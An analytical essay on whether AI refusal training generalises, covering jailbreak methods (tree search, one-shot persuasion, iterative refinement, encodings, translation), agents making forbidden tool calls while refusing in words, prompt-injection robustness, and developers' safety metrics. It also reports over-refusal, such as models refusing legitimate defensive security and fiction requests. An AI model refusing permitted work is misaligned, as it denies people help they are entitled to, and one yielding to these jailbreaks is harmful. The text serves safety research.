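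Commercial models have the same weakness. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for handling confidential data and asked them to misuse the tools. Most of the requests included a jailbreak. With neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of tests, compared with 21–33% for the other models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of the tests. In tests where a model used at least one tool, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

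Cartagena and Teixeira also looked for conversations in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. Even with safety instructions, they found 219, about 5% of the tests. Some of these may be less serious than they sound, because a model that opens a confidential file and then declines to reveal the contents has broken a rule but hasn't shown the user the file. It seems more serious that, with neutral instructions, the five models other than Claude made a forbidden call and also disclosed personal data in 42–57% of tests.

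Claude often identified the manipulation in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. In one case it decided it could rely on the tools' own access controls. That is sensible if the controls work, but a model usually can't check whether they do.

Tools that only inspect pictures can also weaken refusal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, models that handle both images and text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer restored some refusals, so the drop may be partly due to models losing track of the request as tool results accumulated.

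### When the request may be defensive

Refusal can also carry over too far, to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and security work is especially prone to this.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending computer networks in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The study counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

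Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Campbell and colleagues emphasize this difference, but the overall refusal rate implies that only about 5% of prompts contained such words, so most refused prompts contained none. They also found that a prompt's general meaning predicted refusal much better than the presence of particular words.

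Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. Removing these statements from the same prompts lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers may claim permission more often than defenders do, which would make the claim a reason for suspicion. By the same calculation as before, only about 6% of the students' prompts included one.

Developers have begun to address this by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three levels of access. The first covers defensive work such as malware analysis. The second lets approved organisations develop exploits and test systems they have permission to attack, and the third extends this to critical infrastructure. A request for an exploit that Fable 5's classifiers should block from a member of the public may therefore be acceptable from an approved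 tester using Mythos 5.2. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose are forbidden at every level.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, with two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the first removes extra safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, which still refuses some requests, such as testing attacks on live systems. The second provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained this model to refuse less. A test that treated all those requests as malicious would show high residual compliance for GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though the model was doing what OpenAI intended.

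### Failed generalisation or chosen policy?

A difference in refusal rates is a failure of generalisation if the developer wanted the model to refuse in both cases. Published policies are the best evidence of what developers want, although they aren't always conclusive.

The persuasion results on extreme acts are clearly failures. Kowal and colleagues found that the responses broke the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3 Pro also argued for mass murder more often when it reasoned less, which Google probably did not intend. The results on conspiracy theories are less clearly failures. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for them only 15–20% of the time, but this may be deliberate, since people write one-sided arguments for debates and fiction.

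Differences between languages are also failures, as I know of no developer that wants its model to refuse less in Hindi than in English. The differences between subjects in IndicSafeEval are harder to interpret. Mondal and colleagues judged responses against each developer's usage policy, but these policies are rules for users, and developers don't promise that their models will refuse everything the rules prohibit. A high compliance rate in the category of tailored financial advice may just mean that the developer never trained the model to refuse such requests.

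A model that refuses a request in chat but performs the same act with tools has also failed, potentially more harmfully. However, the exact rates depend on rules that the researchers wrote. For example, a hospital's agent has to open patient records, and whether a request is acceptable depends on the hospital's permissions.

In cybersecurity, much of the variation in refusals comes from policy. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses, and its deliberately cautious classifiers block a large share of the low-risk requests. The company also wants to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but let it find easier ones. This boundary will move as competitors improve, even if Fable doesn't change.

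How cautious to make a model is also partly a choice, but caution doesn't explain everything. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) paired 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with harmless counterparts. On scales from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 and 1.4. These scores look like opposite choices about the same trade-off. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. Its risk was moderately higher than Claude's, but its over-refusal was only about a quarter as high, which suggests that it was also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

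Some refusals are mistakes even by the developer's own rules. Anthropic warns approved security professionals that its models and classifiers may still block work their access level allows.

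## Does refusal carry over from one style of attack to another?

An attacker can also make the same request using a different style of attack. The bookshop assistant may refuse to name the murderer when a customer asks in code, but do so when a customer claims to be translating the novel. A developer that has trained its model against one style of attack needs to know how well that training protects against the others.

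### Four attacks on three Claude models

Franco's study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories and 55 subcategories, including cybercrime, child safety and intellectual property.

The first family of attacks wraps a request in a fixed disguise, such as an encoding, that isn't adjusted based on the target model's replies. In iterative refinement, a second AI model uses those replies to keep rewording the request. Tree search does the same along several branches at once and drops the weak ones. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once, adding a justification that makes it sound reasonable.

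A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models then reviewed each one, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
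| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, while tree search succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts. Counting by request instead of by attempt narrows the gap, but tree search was still at least eight times as successful against Opus 4.8.

Adapting to the model's replies explains only part of this. Tree search normally sends its first batch of rewordings before seeing any reply, and that first step produced just over half of its successes (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). The judges confirmed 393 and 685 successes, so the totals of 477 and 670 seem to come from a different count. One-shot persuasion never adapts, yet it did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1.

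Most of the successful attacks gave the request a new apparent purpose, such as research or staff training. An encoded request for ransomware is still plainly a request for ransomware once the model decodes it, and developers can collect examples of known encodings. A plausible professional reason is harder to train against because some people who give one are telling the truth.

Tree search stopped after three steps, so the early successes don't establish Franco's inference that longer searches bring diminishing returns. Easy requests tend to succeed first in any long attack, as in the repeated-attempt experiments described earlier, and three steps are too few to infer what an attacker would get from seven hours of work.

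### Replies and empty responses

The models sometimes returned no text at all, which counts as resistance, so

success rate = share of attempts that got a reply × share of replies that were harmful

Under tree search, Opus 4.8 replied about 84% of the time and gave harmful help in 10.1% of those replies, for an overall rate of roughly 8.5%. Fable 5 gave harmful help in a similar share of its replies (9.7%) but replied only about 52% of the time, which lowered its overall rate to roughly 5.0%. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from empty responses. Under persuasion, the models still differed widely when only replies were counted, from 0.7% harmful for Fable 5 to 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion.

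This interpretation is tentative because many of the empty responses may have come from a classifier, and a refusal in words counts here as a reply.

Comparing only the replies isn't fair either, because each model replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5's safeguards blocked the most blatant attempts, the ones that got through were the hardest to refuse, and 9.7% would understate the underlying model's resistance. For an attacker who only wants an answer, an empty response is a failure whatever caused it.

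### Each model's weak subjects

The models failed on different subjects. When tree search and persuasion were combined, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing or ransomware and 21.9% for software exploits. Neither Fable model gave any confirmed help with exploits. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was the most resistant model overall but did worst of the three on misinformation (21.7%).

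An overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of requests. A bank worried about fraud would put Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5.1, and a company worried about ransomware would reverse the order.

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, resistance also improved against one style of attack and weakened against another. Tree search on child-safety requests, one of Fable 5's weakest areas, succeeded about half as often against the newer model (5.5%, down from 10.2%). Persuasion, which had almost never worked against Fable 5, succeeded in about one in 13 attempts against Fable 5.1. It seems likely that Anthropic trained specifically against the child-safety failures, though the study doesn't document this. If it did, that training did not visibly improve resistance to persuasion.

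### A newer model that resisted less

Fable 5.1 came out after Fable 5 but was the easiest of the three models to break. Each model faced 15,652 attempts from the two attack families that Franco ran on all three, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and never reran the Fable 5 attacks with the newer attacker. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is.

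Franco answers that a better attacker should have raised success about equally everywhere. Instead, success rose about 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search, and it fell for child safety. This helps but doesn't settle the matter, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, whereas tree search can make up for a clumsy message with further tries. A better writer could therefore plausibly help persuasion much more. Franco defends the direction of the change but leaves its size uncertain.

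The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. When all five had to agree, the combined rates were 4.11% for Fable 5.1, 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 0.82% for Fable 5. When one judge was enough, Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, at 10.39%, just above Fable 5.1's 9.91%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. No human has checked the verdicts on a large scale.

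In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, a defensive note or an educational framing, then gave what was asked for anyway. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise.

Some of the campaigns are incomplete. Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8. It covered 27 for Fable 5 before a technical fault stopped it, and Franco abandoned it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Franco also accessed the models through an API, which leaves out some of a finished product's protections, such as account monitoring. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which the study doesn't cover.

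A similar step backwards nearly happened at OpenAI. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including a variant with the biology classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this early variant rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, unlike pre-release versions of earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have seen no difference, even though one layer of protection was almost gone.

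### Training on one attack and testing on others

Experiments on open models can show whether training against one attack protects against another, but comparisons of finished products can't, because outsiders don't know what the developer trained on.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker started without any examples of jailbreaks and earned a reward only when a rewording both drew out a harmful answer and kept the meaning of the original request. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, practised on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewordings that had worked on it, with the reward

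reward = 0 for complying, or 0.55 + 0.45 × Q for refusing

where Q, from 0 to 1, rates how good the refusal is. Even the worst refusal therefore earned far more than compliance. After this stage the model refused 48% of the rewordings, up from none. The researchers then trained it on its own best refusals, with some written by another model where it had produced none, and mixed in helpful answers to harmless questions.

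They tested the trained model on five attacks not used in training. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over two sets of requests, and lower scores are safer.

| Attack | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts by mutation) | 0.56 | 0.22 | −62% |
| One-shot persuasion | 0.56 | 0.27 | −52% |
| Tree search | 0.54 | 0.27 | −50% |
| Iterative refinement | 0.67 | 0.51 | −24% |
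| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | +48% |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | −43% |

Refusal carried over quite well to three unfamiliar attacks, poorly to one, and not at all to translation. On one of the two collections, the refusal rate for translated requests fell from 92% to 77%. The researchers attribute this drop to a slight weakening of safety across languages during training. The resulting answers still scored low for harm.

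Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that iterative refinement may have held up better because it adapts to the defender's refusals. Adaptation can't be the whole explanation, since tree search also adapts and its score halved.

The defender blocked every prompt in a standard set recorded from earlier runs of iterative refinement, but it refused only 11% to 15% of the time when attacked live with the same method. Defences tested only on known attacks have often failed once an attacker adapted to them.

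To test whether the choice of training attacks mattered, the researchers repeated the procedure with recorded iterative-refinement prompts in place of their attacker's rewordings. This second defender improved sharply against iterative refinement but less against tree search, persuasion and AutoDAN. Its average score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the first defender. Training on a single family of attacks therefore gave some protection against others, but training with an attacker that had found its own approaches gave more. Further training brought the reduction to 76.0% by the third round, with smaller gains each time. These results come from one small model and automated judges.

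### From single messages to conversations

Most refusal training uses single messages, but many attacks are spread over a conversation. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on single messages alone can protect a model over several turns. They used 400 harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one, then ran seven multi-turn attacks against five open models.

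Refusal trained with existing methods carried over poorly between styles of attack. Before any extra training, the attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 59.9% of the time on average. Five of the seven existing methods raised that average, and the best lowered it only to 58.9%. TRACE lowered it to 27.1%.

TRACE works on the individual tokens of a response. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" clearly signals a refusal and "I" hardly does, although "I" is where this refusal starts. TRACE passes some of the credit back to earlier tokens:

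credit for a token = its own refusal signal + λ × credit for the next token

The refusal signal compares a token's probability in the original model with its probability in a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. Suppose the signals for the three words are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. "Cannot" then gets 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, and "I" gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.2 instead of 0.1. With λ at zero, earlier words got no credit for later ones, and attacks on Llama succeeded 43.6% of the time. They succeeded 27.1% of the time at 0.5 and 40.3% at 0.9, so giving later words too much weight also weakened the defense. A second part of the method makes harmful continuations, and likely alternatives to them, less probable.

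Li and colleagues also worked out what would have to be true for single-message training to protect a conversation. Their bound is

expected unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the risk if the original model had written the next token at each point in the same conversations, and ρ is the share of that risk that arises in situations with a counterpart in the training data. Δ is how strongly training suppressed unsafe text in those counterparts, and ε is how much suppression can be lost between the counterpart and the real conversation. L is any new risk elsewhere.

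Suppose training covers 80% of the risk, cuts unsafe text there to a tenth and creates no new risk. If nothing is lost in the comparisons, the limit falls to 28% of B. If ε allows a factor of two in each comparison, the limit is 52%. Above a factor of about 3.2, the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. Nobody has measured ρ or ε for these models, and the researchers acknowledge that neither can be inferred from a low attack success rate. The bound is useful mainly because it distinguishes two reasons refusal might not carry over. Either the training never covered anything similar, or it did but the similarity wasn't close enough.

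TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack, averaging 29.0%, but one attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B. The researchers tuned TRACE on Llama using the same tests they report, which probably makes the Llama results look slightly better than they should. The seven results for the original Qwen 3.5 27B match those for the original Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error and makes the improvement on that Qwen model hard to judge.

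### What stronger refusal costs

Both experiments also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. For TRACE on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers varied one training setting and measured both attack success and over-refusal.

| | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| TRACE, setting 0.01 | 31.3% | 12.2% |
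| TRACE, setting 0.05 (default) | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| TRACE, setting 0.1 | 25.6% | 22.9% |
| TRACE, setting 0.2 | 23.6% | 47.5% |

Between the lowest and highest settings, attack success fell from 31% to 24%, while refusal of harmless questions rose from 12% to 48%. Moving from the original model to the lowest setting cut attack success by 28.6 percentage points and raised refusal of harmless questions by 6.7 points. The last step, from 0.1 to 0.2, cut attack success by only 2.0 points and raised refusal of harmless questions by 24.6. A developer would have little reason to take that last step unless the few remaining successes were catastrophic.

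CHASE reduced helpfulness more. The trained defender answered only 44.4% of the XSTest questions, whereas the same Llama model refused just 5.5% of them before training in the TRACE experiments, although the scoring may differ. The defender's average score on a test of general conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The reward in the first training stage probably contributed, because that stage contained only harmful requests and a model could refuse them all without losing any reward.

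Most of the harmless questions that the defender refused involved fiction or figures of speech. It answered 96% of harmless questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a reasonable tradeoff, citing a 2023 study in which 98% of jailbreaks in circulation relied on some kind of pretence. Their argument is fair for a bank's customer-service assistant but poor for a tool that novelists use.

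The choice of harmless test can completely hide a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests from another collection, and that 0% appears in the paper's summary. TRACE lost at most 1.23 percentage points on two multiple-choice tests, but the model doesn't write an answer in those tests, so it has no opportunity to refuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better outcome for a much larger model. It describes Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning here that Astra handles more harmful requests safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra was also harder to jailbreak. In a set of cybersecurity tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59%.

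OpenAI tried to test whether this resistance carries over. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Its multi-turn tests used adaptive attackers that it had also kept out of training. OpenAI describes these as "quite different" from the training attackers but doesn't say how. Astra did better than earlier models on both sets of tests, with the production safeguards switched off. The fixed tests favour Astra somewhat, because the attackers wrote those prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models.

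The results for Astra and TRACE are compatible. TRACE's table shows results for one model as its training becomes stricter, while OpenAI compared different models. A more capable model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI also measured the two improvements on different material. The Pareto result comes from difficult conversations based on real use, so it doesn't show how often Astra refuses a harmless request that looks like a jailbreak.

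Developers can also tighten the safeguards around a model instead of making the model itself refuse more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, as a precaution against adaptive attacks. It conceded that this inconveniences legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

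## What do developers measure?

OpenAI's "Pareto improvement" for GPT-6 Astra combines two scores, one for handling harmful requests safely and one for answering harmless requests. Anthropic tests its models with a similar pair of scores. Both companies also run harder tests that involve conversations, tools, and hired or automated attackers. Each test measures something different, so the same model can score 99% on one and much less on another.

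### Single requests

In Anthropic's simplest test, the model receives one message asking for something harmful, and the score is the share of responses that are harmless. A companion test uses benign requests on sensitive topics and counts refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of the harmful requests. It refused 0.23% of the benign ones, mostly requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. That rate is low, but it is more than four times Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05%.

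*Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (the forerunner of Mythos 5), reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Scores this close to 100% are easier to compare by failure rate. Mythos Preview failed on about 2.2% of the requests, nearly three times the 0.8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed the test since earlier cards, for instance by adding a category for illegal drugs, so the 97.84% isn't directly comparable with the 99.78% for Opus 4.5.

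Results for later models have been mixed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

The September result is relevant to a dispute over Franco's study, which found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 but used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model. Anthropic's test did not change the attacker and still found a decline, which makes it more likely that at least part of the drop in resistance Franco measured was real.

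OpenAI has used an automated grader to score each response on two measures, not_unsafe and not_overrefuse. By OpenAI's definitions, a response passes not_unsafe if it contains nothing unsafe under the company's policy and Model Spec, and passes not_overrefuse if the model complied with a benign request. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's primary measure is "safe completion rate", which also covers any actions the model takes.

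A safe completion isn't necessarily a refusal. If a customer asks the bookshop assistant who killed the count, its response counts as safe if it declines, describes the count's castle, or misunderstands and recommends a cookbook. This measure suits the study of residual compliance because the customer doesn't learn the murderer's name in any of these cases. But a 98% safe completion rate doesn't mean that the model refused 98% of requests.

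OpenAI built its current test to be hard because its models had scored almost perfectly on the older one. The new test is built around conversations from real use in which existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Choosing requests this way can exaggerate how much safer a new model is than an older one. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 10% of requests at random, and testers collect 100 requests that the older model failed. The newer model will fail only about ten of them, so it will look ten times as safe unless the testers rerun the older model, which would also fail about ten. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, so it seems to rerun them.

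The October 2026 scores for GPT-6 Sol, the model behind paid ChatGPT accounts, were 0.980 on prompts about severe biological and chemical threats and 0.971 on dual-use prompts in the same field. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.954 and 0.945, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The failure rate on severe threats therefore fell from 4.6% to 2.0%. The two generations scored about the same on cybersecurity.

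### Known jailbreaks

Neither company relies only on plain requests. OpenAI's StrongReject test, as described by OpenAI in December 2025, inserts a known jailbreak into a request for disallowed content. The test is named after the academic benchmark whose scoring formula appeared earlier, but instead of using that formula, OpenAI scores each response as a pass or a fail with not_unsafe.

By the time of GPT-5.2, most of this test had become too easy, so OpenAI removed the examples on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Such filtering can lower a model's score even though its behaviour hasn't changed. For example, if a model fails 20 of 1,000 examples and testers remove 900 that no model fails, its score drops from 98% to 80%. The filtered score is better for telling models apart but worse as an estimate of how often known jailbreaks work.

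On the filtered test, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor, and the faster "instant" version did worse. OpenAI attributed some of the instant version's errors to the grader. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline on requests about illegal activity.

The fixed jailbreak tests in the Astra card cover biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. The score is the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra scored 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59%, so the failure rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

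The 91.5% applies to GPT-6 Astra, not its successor. Before publishing the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, OpenAI had noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted where both models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with reporting the decline plainly and describes it as partly mitigated.

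Such a decline can surface shortly before release. After the test of GPT-6.2 Astra described earlier, SecureBio reported the missing refusals to OpenAI on 30 October, 18 days before the public release.

### Conversations and attack budgets

Anthropic also tests how its models behave over several turns. Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8, though its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted in conversations about reducing harm. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, despite its weaker results on single requests. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing threats. The model tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier than previous models did.

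A model that refuses in the second message of a conversation has usually revealed less than one that refuses in the eighth. A single pass or fail for the whole conversation would hide this difference.

OpenAI's multi-turn test, which uses adaptive attackers, comes closer to measuring a sustained attack. OpenAI reports a worst-case score for a budget of n attempts, where the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This score is one minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, which the formula for repeated attempts gives.

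Testers can estimate the score for several budgets from one set of attempts. If they attack a request N times and get unsafe help c times, the chance that n attempts picked at random from those N were all safe is

safe after n attempts = C(N − c, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over requests gives the score. As an invented example, take four requests, each attacked ten times. Two never produce unsafe help, one does so once, and one does so three times.

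| Attempts allowed | Average worst-case score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 50% |

All three scores describe the same 40 attempts. A developer that published only the first would report that its model is safe 90% of the time, even though an attacker with ten tries gets help with half of the requests. If the curve levels off, the model's remaining refusals are probably hard to break. If it is still falling at the largest number of attempts tested, an attacker who kept trying would get help with more requests.

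OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) repeats the company's multi-turn test and reports that both models beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. A lead at every budget is stronger evidence than a lead on single attempts, because it makes it less likely that the newer models merely fail on later tries instead.

The Astra card also uses "defender success rate" for a different quantity. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, OpenAI averages the rate over individual queries. On that measure, robustness to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every query carried the same independent risk, the chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure would be

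0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%

compared with about 2% at the older rate. The improvement is large, but even 99.79% per query would leave roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one failure in 100 queries. The worst-case score for jailbreaks already includes repetition, so the two defender success rates shouldn't be compared directly.

Few of these tests cover an attacker who returns in a new session. One exception is OpenAI's set of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, which it runs with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on all of these sets. However, they measure whether a model detects danger to the user or to others, not whether it resists someone who deliberately spreads a hacking project over a month.

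### Agents

For agents, Anthropic separately tests malicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and malicious computer use, in which the model operates a computer. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one such test. A perfect score on 150 requests still leaves room for a fair amount of residual compliance. If the true failure rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

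0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

so the result is good evidence that the rate on requests like these was below about 2%. It can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%, and attackers who can send thousands of requests would notice the difference.

Across all its agent tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to or better than Opus 4.8. But in the tests described earlier, which ran without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, so newer models in the same family evidently don't always refuse more.

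Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an online influence campaign by itself. It uses a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, which has no safeguards, to measure ability, and the fully trained version to measure willingness. The helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign unaided, and the fully trained version refused. Without the helpful-only version, nobody could tell whether a campaign failed because of good safety training or a lack of skill. SecureBio also used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards in its tests.

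In OpenAI's agent tests, graders judge the actions a model takes as well as its final message, so a late refusal doesn't hide earlier harmful steps. OpenAI reports that Astra recognised potential harm in requests better than earlier models did and avoided harmful actions more often.

### Which safeguards are switched on

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic tests its models with and without one. On its website, claude.ai, the system prompt contains safety instructions. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better there than through the programming interface with no system prompt, in both single requests and conversations. Anthropic found that safety instructions also helped Mythos 5.1.

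The claude.ai figure is not a property of the model, so a company that builds its own product on Claude and writes no safety instructions should expect results closer to the lower score.

OpenAI switches off its production safeguards for the main safe completion tests and the jailbreak tests, so those scores measure the trained model alone. It leaves its protections for teenagers on when testing how the model treats users under 18. Anthropic's Opus 5 card states that its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified, but that statement is meant to distinguish the released model from the helpful-only version and does not show whether classifiers were running in any particular test.

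### Hours without a universal jailbreak

In some tests, developers hire experts or offer rewards to outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. The result is the number of hours people spent and whether they found one, rather than a percentage.

Universal jailbreaks matter because an attacker pays the cost of finding one only once:

time per harmful answer = search time ÷ number of requests it works on + time per use

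Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, works on 100 requests and takes two minutes to use each time. The attacker gets 100 answers in about ten hours, or about six minutes each. If every request needed its own seven-hour search, 100 answers would take about 700 hours. The figures are invented, although seven hours was the longest time in the UK AI Security Institute's tests described earlier. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with people who couldn't have found it.

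A long search that finds nothing puts a limit on how easy such jailbreaks are to find. If testers find them at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ T, so

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ hours of testing

If testers search for 1,000 hours without finding a successful attack, the true rate could still be as high as one per 333 hours. At that rate, a lone attacker would probably find nothing in a weekend, but 1,000 people trying for three hours each would be expected to find about nine.

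The steady rate is a generous assumption. Five specialists who work for 200 hours each and 500 newcomers who work for two hours each both log 1,000 hours, but the specialists learn from their failures while the newcomers mostly repeat the same early attempts. Developers who report hours therefore need to describe at least who the testers were, what access they had and how many requests a jailbreak had to work on to count.

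Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is compatible with Franco's success rates of several per cent against the same model, because severity depends on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, and an attacker can succeed at many small frauds without finding a critical jailbreak. Opus 5's protections against chemical and biological weapons combine classifiers, a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, and ways of responding quickly to new ones.

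OpenAI has been more open about finding universal jailbreaks. It searched for them with intensive automated testing before releasing GPT-5.6, and says it then extended its safeguards to cover more of those it found. A developer that searches well will find more jailbreaks than one that barely looks, so a short list isn't necessarily a good sign.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

These scores can't rank companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI use different requests and judge responses by different policies. OpenAI cautions against comparing even its own scores across system cards. Comparisons that include Google, Amazon and xAI therefore depend on outside testers who send the same requests to each company's models, as Cisco did.

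Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a comparison of this kind on 1 December. The company, which tests and ranks AI models, built its Safety Index from five evaluations. Four are its own versions of public tests, including FORTRESS, the collection of paired harmful and harmless requests described earlier. The company wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse when attacked with common adversarial techniques. The launch chart covers 56 models.

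For each type of harm, the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Refusals count for more. With an ordinary weighted average, the score would be

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

with w above one half. The following example uses invented models and an invented weight of two-thirds.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
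|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |
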